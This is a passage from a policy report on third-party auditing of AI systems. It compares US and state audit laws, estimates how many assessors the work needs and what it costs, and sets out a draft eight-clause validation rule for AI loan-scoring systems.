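| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers whose tools meet a narrow definition | Do selection rates differ by sex, race or ethnicity? | Nobody | $500 to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Did the developer follow the act and its own framework? | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
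| California SB 813 | Nobody | Depends on the audit | State agency | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Does the system meet state risk standards? | State agency | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, every six months | Are the safeguards adequate? | Federal government | Up to $1 million a day |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Do the company's controls work? | Nobody | None |

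### Assessors and what they cost

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* observes that the 2028 start date in Illinois gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise that the law will require. Illinois may have chosen the date partly for that reason. Few auditors may be needed. If ten companies met the Illinois test and each audit took 100 person-weeks, roughly what Apollo Research is spending on one question at OpenAI, about 22 full-time auditors could do the work. The difficulty is finding enough people with the right skills whom AI companies have not already hired.

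Everyday systems need far more assessors, but with more ordinary skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, which means checking and communicating whether AI is trustworthy. These companies contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But the market includes companies that check their own AI, and independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it, so far fewer than 524 could validate a lending system.

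Under the roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to build a profession of assessors before making rules for it. The department would bring interested groups together to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, and might later add professional certification or registration. This order makes sense, since a certificate means little until people agree on what its holder should know. It could also cause a long delay, because few companies may pay for certified assessors without a legal requirement. EU lawmakers face a similar problem with notified bodies, because member states must designate enough of them before the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

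Supervising the assessors costs money too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register, which included a way for the public to report misconduct, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 200 auditors enrolled and each did ten audits a year, that would add $2,500 to $5,000 to the cost of each audit. With only 20 auditors, it would add $25,000 to $50,000. A state with few auditors might do better to share a register with neighbouring states.

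The audits themselves cost much more. The US Chamber of Commerce estimates hundreds of thousands of dollars, though reliable prices for particular kinds of audit are scarce. A simple comparison of selection rates should cost far less than an investigation of a frontier developer, so a legislature that uses one average price for both will probably misjudge the rules requiring them.

### A draft rule for the lending system

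A proportionate requirement for systems like the one at the invented bank might read as follows:

1. The rule covers any AI system that scores, ranks or recommends decisions on at least 10,000 loan applications a year, counted across every lender that uses the product. Having a person make the final decision does not exempt it. A lender that considers its system exempt must tell the bank supervisor why.
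2. An outside validator tests the system before its first use, every two years after that, and whenever the model, type of loan or customer base changes significantly. After a change, the validator may repeat only the affected tests. The lender's own staff monitor results every quarter.
3. The validator files a plan before testing. The tests compare predicted with actual defaults, and approval rates between groups with similar finances. They also cover applicants with unusual records, such as seasonal workers. Once the system is in use, the validator plants known errors to measure how many the loan officers catch, and counts their needless overrides.
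4. The supervisor assigns a validator accredited for lending systems and sets the fee. The validator may not sell other services to the lender or developer.
5. The lender and developer provide the exact version in use, at least a year of applications, repayment records and technical documents. If they withhold evidence that a test needs, the system fails that test.
6. The lender's board, the developer and the supervisor receive the full findings, except that trade secrets go only to the supervisor and their owner. The public receives a short statement of the version, use, results and anything the validator could not test.
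7. A system fails if actual defaults exceed predictions by more than 20%, or if approval rates differ by two points or more, chance is an unlikely explanation and the lender cannot justify the difference. Loan officers then decide the affected applications without the system until it passes a new test.
8. The supervisor can fine the lender or developer for each day of a violation and order either to withdraw the system. Passing does not protect anyone from a lawsuit.

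The first clause closes the gap that weakened Local Law 144 and also deals with small lenders. A credit union with 2,000 applications a year could not reliably detect a three-point gap in its own records, because chance would typically move the difference by about 2.8 points if a fifth of the applicants belonged to the minority. Twenty credit unions using the same product have 40,000 applications between them, which reduces the typical chance variation to about 0.6 points. One shared validation for $300,000 every two years would cost them $3.75 per application, compared with $150 if each credit union paid for its own every year. Each would still need a cheaper check that the product suits its local customers.

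The amount of data in the fifth clause also matters. If the validator tested only 3,000 of the bank's applications, a standard significance test would detect the three-point gap about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 13,300 applications. Running a finished model on old files takes little computing, so there is little reason not to use all 100,000 applications from the year.

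The limit on defaults allows for chance. In a group of 5,000 borrowers with 200 predicted defaults, the system would fail at 241 or more, which is nearly three times the typical chance variation above the prediction. The system in the earlier example, with 290 defaults, would fail by a wide margin. In a recession the supervisor would need to adjust the limit, or nearly every lender's system would fail at once.

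A failure would inconvenience the bank but would not stop it lending. If the fault were the gap in approval rates, the officers would decide the applications that the system had marked for refusal. There are about 40,600 of those a year, so during a two-month repair each of the twenty officers would judge roughly 330 files unaided. Each officer already reviews more than 800 files in that time, though the unaided ones would take longer.

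People who think that human oversight and the developer's own testing are enough would object most to the second and fourth clauses. The Business Software Alliance supports compulsory impact assessments, so it might accept a duty to test and keep records, but it would probably want the developer and bank to do the testing. Others would replace the limits in the seventh clause with ordinary liability, and would ask why a lender should have to stop using a profitable system when no customer has complained. The answer depends on whether customers could know they had reason to complain.

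Supporters of a separate internal team would keep most of the tests but change who runs them. Bad default predictions lose the bank money, while unequal treatment mostly harms other people. A reasonable compromise would therefore leave the tests of default predictions to the bank's team, with the supervisor repeating one in five, and have an outsider run the group comparisons. These supporters might also ask for permission to launch a system early in an emergency, as US bank supervisors now allow.

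Supporters of outside validation consider the draft too lenient. Some would lower the threshold of 10,000 applications, since a system that treats 9,000 people unfairly does serious harm. Others would shorten the two-year interval, require the full findings to be published, or bar lenders from justifying a proven gap in approval rates. The last change would be the hardest to write into law, because such a gap can reflect a real difference in ability to repay that the validator's data did not capture.
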